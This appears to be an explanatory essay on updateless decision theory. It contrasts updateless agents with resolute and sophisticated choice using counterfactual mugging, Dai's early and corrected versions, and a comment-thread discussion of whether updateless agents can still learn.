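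An agent that updates in the ordinary way and has observed *o* picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[U | *a*, *o*]. An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest E[U | π], then does what π prescribes for *o*.

This looks like resolute choice, and the two often agree. They can differ in counterfactual mugging, the standard example. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses you $100.

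| Policy | Hears of the game before Omega's prediction | First hears of it after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | refuses | refuses |
| Resolute | plans to pay, and pays | refuses, having made no plan |
| Updateless | pays | pays |

A resolute agent sticks to a plan it actually adopted. An updateless agent acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including commitments it never thought of. It doesn't need to save a plan, because it can work out the best policy again at each choice. But it needs its prior beliefs to do this, so an agent that overwrites its beliefs as it learns would need a record of the old ones.

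Updateless decision theory wouldn't help the purchasing agent. It requires an agent to maximize expected utility, but an agent with cyclic preferences over suppliers has no utilities for them to maximize. McClennen meant resolute choice for agents like this one, whereas updateless decision theory keeps expected utility and changes the beliefs the agent uses to calculate it. Updateless decision theory also treats the agent's choice as evidence about what a predictor has done, which resolute choice doesn't require.

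Dai's first version chose the best action for each observation separately, a flaw that resembles Machina's example of the mother and her coin. Suppose someone shows the agent a coin toss and offers it $10 or $20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Taking $20 in both cases is best. But if the agent's prior belief is that it would probably take $10 after the other result, the first version takes $10 after this one too. The corrected version compares whole policies, so it always takes the $20.

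An updateless agent can still learn. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that such an agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted. The post's author agrees, but points out that the agent's prior beliefs still determine which news should change its behaviour. If those beliefs are poor, the agent may ignore something important because its past self didn't see why it would matter. It is then like the purchasing agent with a bad plan, except that it never chose to adopt one.

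One commenter suggests a compromise in which the agent is updateless about what it observes but always uses the results of its own calculations. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it wouldn't have to keep commitments that further thought showed to be mistakes. The commenter accepts that such an agent would lose out in some cases where a predictor rewards agents for ignoring what they have worked out. The author doubts that other agents would all accept the same limit, since some might gain by committing before thinking things through.
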